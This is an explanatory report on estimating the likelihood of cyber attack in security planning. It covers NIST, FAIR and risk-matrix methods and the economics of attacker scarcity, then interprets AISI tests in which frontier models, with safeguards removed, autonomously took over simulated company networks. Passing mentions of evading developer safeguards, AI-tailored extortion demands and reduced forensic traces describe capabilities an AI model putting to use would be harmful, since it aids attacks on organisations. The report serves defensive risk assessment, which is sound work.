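# Frontier AI and the likelihood of attack in security planning

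## What a likelihood estimate says and how it is made

In security planning, likelihood is the chance that a given kind of attack succeeds against an organisation in a stated period, usually a year. Impact is the harm that follows if it does succeed, such as stolen records, halted production or a fine. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security guidance for federal agencies that private firms may also use. Its 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact. The guide also ties every likelihood to a time frame. This matters because, for most firms, a 20% chance of a break-in is much more urgent if it covers the next month than if it covers ten years.

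A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The coding skill that makes it useful to programmers also lets attackers use it to find software flaws and write programs that exploit them. How much this should change an estimate of the likelihood of attack depends on what went into the estimate, and estimation methods differ considerably in how much of that a reader can see.

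### Decisions that rest on the estimate

*Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk register, the table in which most of these estimates are recorded. Each row lists one risk with its likelihood, its impact and its "exposure", which is the likelihood multiplied by the impact. In the paper's example, the managers of a health information system believe there is a 70% chance that attackers will target them and a 30% chance that such an attack would succeed, which gives a 21% chance of a loss. The loss would be about $1.3 million if the attackers destroyed the data and $2.5 million if they disclosed it, so the exposure is between $273,000 and $525,000.

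The example gives no period, but suppose it is a year. A security control (any measure that prevents or limits an attack) that halved an attack's chance of success would then cut the upper figure by $262,500, and would be worth buying at any yearly price below that. If the managers had instead put the chance of being a target at 7%, the same control would save $26,250, and they might well decide to do without it. A risk that an organisation has recorded and decided to live with is an accepted risk. In US federal agencies, a senior official formally and explicitly accepts the remaining risk when authorising a system to operate. NIST lists other decisions that draw on the assessment, including choosing suppliers and suspending a business process until someone has dealt with a new threat. It also warns that the validity of any assessment is "bounded in time", and the same applies to any acceptance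 based on it.

Another example from Quinn and colleagues shows how easily the chance that an attack succeeds can be left out of the calculation. Security leaders put the chance of an attack on a payroll system at 60% and the loss from a successful attack at $2 million, and the register records an exposure of $1.2 million. That figure is correct only if every attack succeeds. With the 30% chance of success from the health example, the exposure would be $360,000. Anyone reviewing another person's register should check whether "likelihood" means the chance of an attack or the chance of a successful one.

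### Three ways to reach a likelihood

An assessor who follows NIST begins with the threat actor, the person, group or state that may attack, and rates it from very low to very high on three characteristics. Capability is the actor's expertise, resources and opportunities, which range from barely enough for one successful attack to enough for many continuous, coordinated attacks. Intent is what the actor wants to achieve, from defacing a website to destroying a core function of the organisation. Targeting is how deliberately the actor has chosen this organisation. Some actors have no particular victim in mind, while others study specific employees and suppliers and repeatedly target the organisation.

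The assessor uses those ratings to judge how likely the actor is to start the attack, and then how likely the attack, once under way, is to do harm given the organisation's weaknesses. A grid combines the two judgements. If an organisation's defences are so poor that any attack would almost certainly do harm, the grid gives an overall likelihood of "low" when the assessor thinks an attack is highly unlikely to start, and "very high" when the assessor thinks it is highly likely to. The judgement about whether anyone will attack can therefore move the result across most of the scale, even when the defences are the same. That judgement often relies on attacker scarcity, the assumption that skilled attackers are few and expensive.

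NIST says the result is a score that assessors assign from evidence, experience and judgement, not a probability in the statistical sense. On the 0 to 100 version of the scale, "moderate" runs from 21 to 79, so a score could more than triple and stay in the same band. For accidents and natural events the scale also gives frequencies ("moderate" is one to ten times a year), but for attacks it gives only verbal descriptions. Two assessors who both write "moderate" may have very different numbers in mind, and a later reader cannot tell what those numbers were.

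Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR, expresses likelihood as a frequency from the start. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) derives the frequency of losses from how often a threat actor acts in a way that could cause a loss and the probability that such an event becomes a loss, which FAIR calls susceptibility. For example, four serious attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success, would produce an average of 0.2 losses a year, or one every five years.

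Analysts can stop there or break each quantity down further. The frequency of threat events depends on how often actors are in a position to act against the asset and on the probability that they then do so. That probability depends on the value they expect, the effort they foresee and the risk they think they run. A tool that only makes attacks less laborious can therefore raise the frequency even if it makes nobody more skilful. Susceptibility compares the attacker's capability with the strength of the defences, and FAIR measures both in percentiles of the whole population of attackers. If a new tool improved every attacker equally, each would keep the same percentile and the capability rating would not change. An analyst revising an old estimate would instead have to lower the rating of the defences, even though the defences themselves were the same.

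A risk matrix is cruder and very common. It sorts likelihood into bands such as "unlikely" and "likely", sorts impact the same way, and gives the level of risk in the cell where the two meet. NIST ends its procedure with one, in which a high-impact event counts as a low risk if its likelihood is low and as a high risk if its likelihood is high. The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* uses a matrix for the 2023 National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious emergencies the country could face. For attacks, officials weigh the actor's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, settle on a percentage for the next two years, and convert it to a score from 1 to 5. Each score stands for a likelihood about five times that of the score below it, and the top score covers everything above 25%. The matrix works well for ranking very different dangers on one page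 but much less well for tracking change, because a likelihood can double without leaving its band, and a risk already in the top band cannot get a higher likelihood score.

### The common structure

Behind all three methods lie the same few quantities, and one formula can hold them:

yearly rate = number of capable and willing actors × attempts per actor × this organisation's share of those attempts × success probability

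The rate is the expected number of successful attacks in a year. Multiplying all the factors before the success probability gives the attempt rate, which is the number of serious attacks the organisation faces in a year, whether or not they succeed. FAIR's frequency of threat events is an attempt rate, and its susceptibility is a success probability. In NIST's terms, capability and intent determine who counts as an actor, targeting determines the organisation's share of attacks, and capability also affects the chance of success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same factors, but with the damage per attack in place of one organisation's share.

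In a hypothetical example, 200 actors are able and willing to mount a certain kind of attack, and each makes 50 serious attempts a year, for a total of 10,000. If one attempt in 20,000 targets this organisation, it faces an average of 0.5 attempts a year. If one in ten of those succeeds, it suffers an average of 0.05 successful attacks a year, or one every 20 years.

A rate can exceed 1 and a probability cannot, so the rate needs a conversion. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−np). The product np is the rate, r. The chance of at least one success in the year is therefore

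yearly probability = 1 − e^(−r)

For r = 0.05 this gives 4.9%. At rates this low the conversion makes little difference, and the FAIR Institute treats "once in 20 years" and "5% in the next 12 months" as equivalent. The conversion matters much more at higher rates. With ten times as many actors and nothing else changed, the rate is 0.5 and the probability is 39%. With a hundred times as many, the rate is 5 and the probability is over 99%. The conversion also makes estimates for different periods comparable. For example, the 25% over two years that marks the Cabinet Office's top band is about 13% over one year.

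A thousand new novices will not succeed as often as the professionals already at work, so it is safer to calculate a rate for each group of attackers and add up the rates. Adding up the probabilities instead would double-count years in which more than one group succeeds. The formula for converting a rate into a probability assumes that successes arrive independently and at a steady pace. Real successes often come in clusters, as when a single flaw lets several attackers in during the same week, and the chance of a year without a successful attack is then somewhat higher than the formula gives.

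### A scale for attackers

Grouping actors requires a common measure. RAND, a US research organisation, published one in 2024 in a study of how to protect AI models from theft. Its five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, classify attacks by the people, time and money behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions unchanged.

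| Level | Comparable to | Budget for the operation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | A world-renowned criminal hacking group |
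| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | A leading state-sponsored group |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states |

OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled employee, who have far less money and skill than a criminal group but already have access. The levels are thresholds on a continuum, and RAND offers the example actors only as an aid to intuition. The scale rates the operation, so a capable criminal group that spends little effort on each of many victims is working at OC2, and an experienced hacker who uses the same attack on everyone is working at OC1. An organisation can therefore have dangerous groups interested in it and still face mostly low-level attempts. Even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed,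 RAND points out that the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. With a hundred attempts at 1% each, that chance is 63%.

The scale also suits a study of AI because RAND defines each level by what an operation is comparable to. A lone attacker whose software did the work of ten professionals for several months would therefore count as OC3, even with no colleagues and perhaps a much smaller budget.

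### Putting probabilities into words

Much of the published evidence on cyber threats comes in phrases. UK intelligence analysts choose theirs from a fixed list, the probability yardstick. The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) ties each phrase to a range:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10% to 20% |
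| Unlikely | About 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | About 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | About 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts prefer phrases to numbers because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more exact than it is. Outsiders are most likely to misread "realistic possibility", which means slightly less than even odds on the yardstick but can mean anything that might happen in ordinary speech. Analysts also give a separate confidence rating of high, moderate or low, which reflects the quality of the information and reasoning and how quickly the subject is changing. New information could easily overturn a "highly likely" judgement made with low confidence.

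The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses the yardstick in its public assessments. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025, reports a realistic possibility (40 to 50%) that critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, assuming defences lag or stay as they are. A register that copies the percentage without that assumption changes the meaning of the judgement. The NCSC also judges that AI will "almost certainly" make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, and so increase the frequency and intensity of cyber threats. "Almost certainly" puts the probability of an increase at 95%, but a likelihood estimate needs the size of the increase, which the judgement does not give for the country or for any one organisation.

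## Finding the assumption that capable attackers are few

The term "attacker scarcity" comes from *Offense at Scale*, a 2026 article by Irregular, a company that tests frontier models for hacking ability. It refers to the unstated assumption in many security plans that sophisticated attacks take rare expertise and a lot of time, so only a few organisations face serious pressure at once. Irregular gives the example of a software company with 50 employees. Experts are unlikely to break into it, even if its defences are poor, because they have more valuable targets. Large companies benefit too. Few attackers can keep up an operation against a well-defended network, so defenders can plan for a limited number of serious attempts.

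Irregular argues that AI is weakening this protection. A model can help attackers without carrying out a whole attack, by speeding up the steps where they used to get stuck for lack of a specialist. The evidence comes from the company's own tests, including a cryptography task of a kind that until recently only human experts could solve. These tests measure skill, but Irregular does not estimate what an attack on the 50-person company would cost or how many people would want to make one. Irregular also sells AI security work, so it gains if readers accept the argument. However, the economic reasoning is older than the company, and readers can check it independently.

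### When an attack pays

An attack made for money is worth making when

success probability × value to the attacker > cost of the attempt

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has a 5% chance of success and the prize is worth $50,000 to the attacker. The expected gain is $2,500. An expert attack that costs $20,000 would lose $17,500 on average, while an automated attack that costs $400 would earn $2,100. At the same 5% chance of success, the expert needs a victim worth more than $400,000 to make a profit, and the automated attacker needs one worth more than $8,000. Even if the automated attack is much worse than the expert's, it makes money on a $50,000 prize as long as its chance of success is above 0.8%.

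The cost of an attack can fall a long way before a particular organisation notices any change. In this example, the attack is still unprofitable when its cost falls from $20,000 to $3,000, but becomes profitable at $2,000. An assessor who saw the first fall and no new attacks might wrongly conclude that cheaper attacks do not matter.

Even a profitable attack may not happen if expert time is scarce. An expert who can make ten attacks a year will choose the ten most profitable, and will skip a small company that would yield an average profit of $5,000 if banks would yield $180,000. This scarcity protects Irregular's software company. Attackers who can run many copies of a program do not have to choose in the same way, although they still have to pay for computing and any human supervision.

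In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2011) used similar reasoning to explain why most internet users come to no harm. They cited a survey in which 90% of users reused passwords across accounts, and estimates that fewer than 5% had an account hijacked in a year. They argued that two billion users cannot each have an attacker looking for their weakest point. Attackers target users in bulk and have to cover the cost of every failure, so their profit depends on how well users as a whole defend themselves.

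In one of their examples, a bank account holds $100 and its password is the name of the owner's dog. Suppose 1% of users choose such a password, and an attacker can automatically find the dog's name for 1% of users and the bank username for 1%. Attacking a million people then opens one account. If a hundred attackers have the same idea, they share the $100, and each earns an average of a ten-thousandth of a cent per person attacked. The careless user is safe because most other people don't use their dog's name as a password, and an attacker can't tell in advance who does.

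*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) calculates how hard it is for an attacker to pick out the people worth attacking. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 must pay off, the attacker needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among those people as among everyone else. Researching each target could help, but it used to take human labour.

AI makes some of that research cheap. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) had language models search half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the failed energy company. A model found over 600 passwords, and more than 95% of the items it flagged were real. A conventional tool found slightly more than 300, with just under 70% real. The cheapest models cost $60 to $100 to run, or less than a dollar per employee, compared with $1.50 in total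 for the conventional tool.

Irregular says that attackers can concentrate on the weakest point while defenders must protect every point. Florêncio and Herley argue that this is true only when an attacker has already chosen a particular victim. The less effort it takes to study each victim separately, the more organisations attackers will single out. Their paper was never a good reason for a company to relax, because it deals with consumers and leaves out persistent, well-resourced attackers and anyone with a motive other than money.

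### Where to look in a written assessment

Assessments rarely state that capable attackers are few. The assumption is usually built into sentences about something else.

| Where | A sentence the reviewer might find | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| List of actors | "The relevant threat actors are two criminal groups and one foreign state." | Who else could make these attacks if they took a tenth of the skill or money? |
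| Base rate | "We have had no serious intrusion in five years, so we put the likelihood at 5% a year." | What did an attack cost in those years, and what does it cost now? |
| Attractiveness | "We are too small to be a target." | How cheap would an attack have to be before we were worth attacking? |
| Simultaneous incidents | "The response team can handle two serious incidents at once, which is more than we have ever had." | What happens to the third? |
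| Patching | "We install critical security updates within 30 days." | How soon after an update comes out can attackers exploit the flaw it fixes? |
| Controls | "Very few attackers could defeat this control, so we rate it adequate." | Would it hold against many different attempts? |

A list of named actors goes out of date quickly even without AI. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* found that 14 of the ransomware groups active in late 2025 had disappeared by the next quarter. Listing types of attacker, such as "organised crime", avoids that problem, but may still leave out lone criminals because they lacked the skill when the list was written.

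The base rate is how often attacks of a given kind have happened to comparable organisations. Five years without a successful attack at one organisation are weak evidence about it. If the chance of a successful attack is 5% each year, the chance of five years without one is 77%, and if the yearly chance is 20%, it is still 33%. If attacks were also harder to carry out during those years, the record reflects conditions that no longer hold. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that past cyber attacks have mostly been by criminals, who hit peripheral targets and did no lasting damage. Criminals prefer such targets because they are easier to attack. A state that wanted to disrupt the financial system would choose other targets, so even a very long record of crime would be a poor guide to what it might do.

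"We are not a target" has often been a reasonable belief. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that many weakly defended firms escaped attack because vulnerable companies far outnumbered trained attackers. It cites UK government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. Each year without an attack then seemed to justify not increasing security spending the next year. Small firms can also become targets for reasons unrelated to AI. *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (Poddar, 2026) reports that ransomware groups have turned to smaller victims as large organisations refuse to pay.

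The chance that a team must handle several incidents at once can rise much faster than the number of incidents. Suppose an organisation has one serious incident a year and each takes a month to resolve. If incidents arrive independently, the chance that three or more are open at any moment is about 1 in 11,000. With twelve incidents a year, it is about 1 in 12. Irregular expects trouble even earlier, when analysts have more alerts than they can read.

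A deadline for installing updates is partly a guess about how long attackers need. Once a software maker releases a fix, attackers can learn about the flaw and write a program to exploit it, which used to take skilled human work. Murphy and Stone expect AI to shorten the time this takes. Human attackers were already faster than some organisations. WannaCry, a self-spreading program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, struck in 2017, two months after Microsoft released the fix. The same year, the credit reporting company Equifax patched most of its systems within days of learning about a flaw but missed one old application. Attackers broke in through it about two months later and took records on some 148 million Americans. A reviewer should therefore ask both how long the deadline is and how many systems missed it.

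When an assessor rates a control as adequate because few people could defeat it, the rating mixes the strength of the control with the number of attempts it will face. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, separates them. If an organisation has n layers of defence, each fails with probability p, and N attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

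If a defense has five layers that each fail one time in ten, a single attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. Ten attempts give a 0.01% chance of a breach, and 10,000 attempts give 9.5%. A defender who can add three more layers of the same quality could offset this thousandfold increase in attempts, bringing the chance back to 0.01%.

The result depends heavily on the layers being independent. If one stolen administrator password opens several layers, those layers count as one. Attackers may also learn from failed attempts. Lohn considers an attacker who can always defeat a layer again after defeating it once. Against the same five layers, that attacker needs about 45 attempts on average instead of 100,000. Defenders then have to notice and remove the attacker during those attempts, so a control's rating should reflect whether anyone is watching it.

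### What earlier tools changed

Attackers could draw on other people's skills long before frontier models existed. In ransomware as a service, one group writes and maintains the software, and affiliates use it against victims for a share of the ransom. The NCSC's 2023 paper *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* concluded that this division of labour, together with easy-to-use tools and online marketplaces, had "lowered barriers to entry". According to IBTimes UK's *Cybercriminals are adopting a 'ransomware as a service' model*, Lindy Cameron, then the NCSC's chief executive, said that the growth of ransomware as a service was leading to more attacks.

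The number of attacks has continued to rise, but attackers' income has not risen with it. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* cites figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, showing that claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025 while the share of victims who paid fell to a record low of 28%. Poddar puts the number of claims that year at nearly 8,000 and reports that payments fell by 8%, to $820 million. That fall may not be real, because Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million as it identifies more payments, and the 2024 total grew to $892 million in the same way. If income was roughly flat, income per claimed attack fell by about a third. However, gangs mostly publish the names of victims who have not paid, so a falling payment rate raises the count of claims even if the number of attacks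 stays the same.

The number of groups also rose for a time. Check Point Research counted 51 active ransomware groups in early 2024 and 85 in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the ten largest groups' share of the victims named on leak sites fell from 68% to 57%. By early 2026, the number of groups had fallen to 71 and the ten largest groups' share had risen to 71%. An assessor cannot work out the number of attacks from the number of groups, because groups differ greatly in size and one group can have many affiliates.

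Denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website or connection until it stops working, had become even easier to buy. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) studied "booter" services, which sell these attacks for about $10 to $20 a month and require almost no skill to use. The trade magazine Professional Security reported that the largest booter was carrying out 30,000 to 50,000 attacks a day. Many customers were gamers retaliating against other players. The paper cites research in which home users made up 89% of US victims and 98% of UK victims, and in which more than half of the attacks lasted less than five minutes. Making these attacks available to almost anyone produced an enormous number of them, but the new users had no grievance against most companies.

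Commercial spyware spread a much rarer ability to a much smaller group. Companies such as Israel's NSO Group sold phone-hacking tools to governments that could not build their own. Known victims include journalists, activists and politicians. The new buyers substantially raised the attempt rate for newspapers and human rights groups, but probably made little difference to a furniture manufacturer.

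The assumption that capable attackers are few was therefore already a poor one for ransomware and simple denial-of-service attacks before AI could do much of the work. It held up better for long, expert intrusions into organisations of no special interest, because none of these tools gave ordinary criminals a cheap substitute for a skilled team working on one victim.

### Other things attackers may lack

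Lack of skill is only one reason attacks are rare. An attacker also needs a motive, a willingness to risk arrest and, if the aim is money, a way to get paid. AI can supply skill without changing any of these. Suppose 1,000 people can carry out a certain kind of attack and 200 of them are willing to. If AI raises the number who can to 100,000, but only 1% of the newcomers are willing, the number of people both able and willing rises to 1,190, about a sixfold increase, even though the number with the skill has grown a hundredfold.

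Motive matters most when attackers care little about cost. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* describes some state attackers as almost indifferent to it. The break-even rule is of little use for predicting their attacks, and the cost of an attack never protected an organisation that such a state wants to disrupt. Cheaper attacks also do not give a state a reason to disrupt, for example, a chain of garden centres.

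Collecting the money can be harder for an attacker than breaking in. Herley points out that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need people called "money mules" to receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that banks cannot reverse. Each mule is good for only one or two transfers, so the supply of mules limits theft more than the supply of stolen passwords does. Ransomware avoids this problem because the victim pays the attacker directly, but the attacker then depends on the victim's willingness to pay. Carlini and colleagues suggest that an AI model could help by reading a victim's files and basing the demand on whatever the victim would most want to keep private.

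Having few ways to get paid discourages attackers but does not limit the damage when they attack anyway. According to Murphy and Stone, WannaCry caused more than $4 billion in losses but brought in only about $250,000 in ransom. An assessor should therefore estimate likelihood from the attacker's likely gain and impact from the organisation's own loss.

The risk of arrest adds to the cost of an attack. Suppose the person behind the $400 attack thinks the chance of arrest is 2% and would pay $200,000 to avoid being arrested. That adds $4,000 to the cost, so an attack with an expected gain of $2,500 is no longer worthwhile. Florêncio and Herley treated this risk as negligible for internet criminals, whereas Murphy and Stone think it deters many people.

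The booter market gives some support to Murphy and Stone. In December 2018 the FBI announced three arrests and the seizure of 15 booter web addresses. Collier and colleagues found that attacks fell by a third for at least ten weeks, though the closure of services, as well as fear of arrest, could explain the drop. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) describes a later study by some of the same researchers, which found that police action repeatedly set the market back without ending it. Booter customers are often teenagers, and professional criminals in countries that will not extradite them probably have less to fear.

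AI could also reduce attackers' risk of arrest. Murphy and Stone note that investigators identify attackers partly by human habits, such as the tools they reuse and the hours they work. Software that writes new tools and runs around the clock leaves fewer of these clues. Investigators may develop better methods in time, but Murphy and Stone expect attackers to have the advantage in the short term.

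## Judging what tests of AI hacking ability show

Skill is the easiest to test of the things an attacker needs. Researchers give a model a target and a computing budget, let it work alone, and record how often it succeeds and what each run costs. In a likelihood estimate, the success rate informs the success probability, and the cost informs the attempt rate, because a cheaper attack is profitable against more organisations. Both numbers come from a test, so an assessor has to judge how well they apply to a real organisation.

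### From a test score to a success probability

A real attack has to pass through several stages, and most tests cover only some of them. A simple breakdown is

success probability = chance of getting in × chance of reaching the goal once inside × chance that nobody stops the attack in time

Suppose two groups of attackers, experienced criminals and novices, each have a 20% chance of getting into a network and then a 50% chance that nobody stops them. If nobody does, the criminals reach their goal 60% of the time and the novices 5% of the time, so the criminals succeed in 6% of attempts and the novices in 0.5%. If a model working alone could reach the goal on this network 90% of the time, anyone able to run it would have at least that chance, and both groups would succeed in at least 9% of attempts.

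Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more an attacker can do with AI than without it. In this example, the experienced criminals' success probability rises by half, while the novices' becomes 18 times as high. Because the same test result can have a much larger effect on one group than another, an assessor should revise the estimate for each group separately.

Breaking the estimate into stages also limits how much a test of one stage can change the total. If attackers who got inside already reached their goal 60% of the time, even a perfect test score would justify multiplying their overall probability of success by only about 1.7. A larger increase would require evidence that AI also helps them get in or avoid being stopped.

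### Short isolated tasks

The simplest tests are self-contained puzzles in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in one small system, then retrieve a hidden piece of text to prove it succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has about 70 such tasks, graded from "technical non-expert" (suitable for someone like a data analyst with little security knowledge) to "expert". No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time.

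AISI also uses the suite to measure how fast this ability is growing. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length for the best models was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun.

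The estimate does not depend on any one model, since leaving one out keeps the February figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Its weakness is that the suite has too few long tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, few people have been timed on those six, and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time, so the suite is now too easy to measure the best models. A sixfold increase in task length also does not make a successful attack six times as likely, because the tasks leave out most of what a real attack involves. The measure is most useful for deciding how often to review an estimate. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, an assessor's view of attackers' tools can be two and a half doublings out of date if it is reviewed only once a year.

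Scores on any test depend on how much computing the testers allow. They usually set the limit in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write and that developers charge for. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its growth measure, to keep old and new models comparable. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested models with much larger budgets and found that scores at a small fixed budget increasingly understate what newer models can do. They suggest treating low-budget scores as evidence about poorly funded attackers and high-budget scores as evidence about well-funded ones. An assessor worried about an attack by a state should therefore not be reassured when a model fails a task at 2.5 million tokens.

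Scores can also be too high if the model's training data included the answers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about this problem, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. The model scored 39% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The new flaws may have been harder, so the gap does not show how much the model had memorised. But 39% is the better guide to how well it would exploit a newly disclosed flaw.

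### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which researchers test attack or defence. It shows whether a model can link many steps and recover from mistakes, which isolated tasks do not. AISI's range "The Last Ones" represents a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers left a route for it to find.

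In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version later finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved AISI's other range at the time, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. The range has separate corporate, management and research sections, follows many standard defensive practices, and contains no planted attack route. The models had no login credentials and had to gain administrative control of the research section. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*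 (2026) reports that both of those OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

| Range | Model | Runs solved | True success rates that fit the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 9% to 61% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 30% to 85% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 9% to 61% |
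| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 9% to 61% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | Above 76% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Above 78% |

The last column allows for luck in a small number of runs. If a model's true success rate is p, it succeeds in all 12 runs with probability p¹². That probability is below 5% when p is less than 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%. A result of 12 out of 12 therefore supports a rate above 78% (a one-sided 95% bound). The other rows use the same 5% cut-off, applied at both ends of the range where some runs failed. Small samples can also make two models look more different than they are. If two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least as much as 6 to 3 almost one time in five.

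Failures need to be interpreted with the same care. A model that fails ten times in a row could still have a true success rate of 26%, and an attacker who can make many attempts needs only one success. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

The 78% figure applies only to Zero Energy. All twelve runs were on that one network, so they are very weak evidence of how many other networks the model could defeat. Even if AISI had picked Zero Energy at random from all company networks, the model's success there would support only the conclusion that it can defeat more than 5% of them. To apply the result more widely, an assessor has to compare Zero Energy with the organisation's own network.

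### How Zero Energy differs from a real company

The Zero Energy range gives almost no evidence about the chance of breaking into a network from outside. A setup error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that, according to AISI, the models effectively started like an attacker who already had a foothold. The next version of the range will test outside and inside starts separately.

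The evidence is strongest on what happens once an attacker is inside, but the test network, Zero Energy, was unusual. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the differences given in AISI's technical report. Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services, real users or clutter from old systems. This gave the models fewer weak points to find but also less to search through. One built-in Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. An organisation with a tidy, fully updated network might do better than Zero Energy, while one with forgotten servers and shared passwords would probably do worse.

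The range the models attacked had automated protection on its computers but no security team to investigate alerts or remove an intruder. For a company that pays people to watch its network around the clock, this is the most important gap between the test and a real attack. It matters much less for a company that does not. Even a security team can still miss an intruder. In tests described in The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), human hackers from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gained high-level control at two organisations, and only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion.

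The run times give a rough idea of whether a good security team could have interrupted the attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and its fastest took 5.3 hours. A team that reliably finds and removes intruders within five hours would have had time to interrupt every run, but one that works only office hours could have missed many of them, since a run of median length that started on Friday evening would be over by Saturday morning.

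AISI also tested the models without their safeguards, which are the developer's measures against harmful use, such as refusals, monitoring and vetted access. The results therefore do not show what a member of the public could do with the released product. In a likelihood estimate, this mostly affects how many attackers to count as capable. Someone has the ability AISI measured if they evade the safeguards or use an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. Open-weight models have so far trailed the leading closed ones by some months.

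Other features of the test make its results too low. AISI regards the results as a minimum because a bigger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the model could improve them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, including an expert.

In the earlier example, the assessor assumed a 90% chance of reaching the goal once inside. Given these differences, a range of 30% to 80% would be easier to justify for a reasonably well-run network. With the same 20% chance of getting in and 50% chance that nobody intervenes, novices with such a model would succeed in 3% to 8% of attempts, compared with 0.5% before. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the defenders, whom the test left out. If the security team stopped nine in ten of these attacks instead of half, the range would fall to 0.6% to 1.6%.

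### What an attempt costs

GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per solve on Zero Energy was $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that the fastest run cost about $50. That figure made headlines, but it is the best of 12 runs. An attacker planning a campaign would have to budget for the average, which may be even higher than the median if a few runs were very long.

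When some attempts fail, the useful figure is

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success probability

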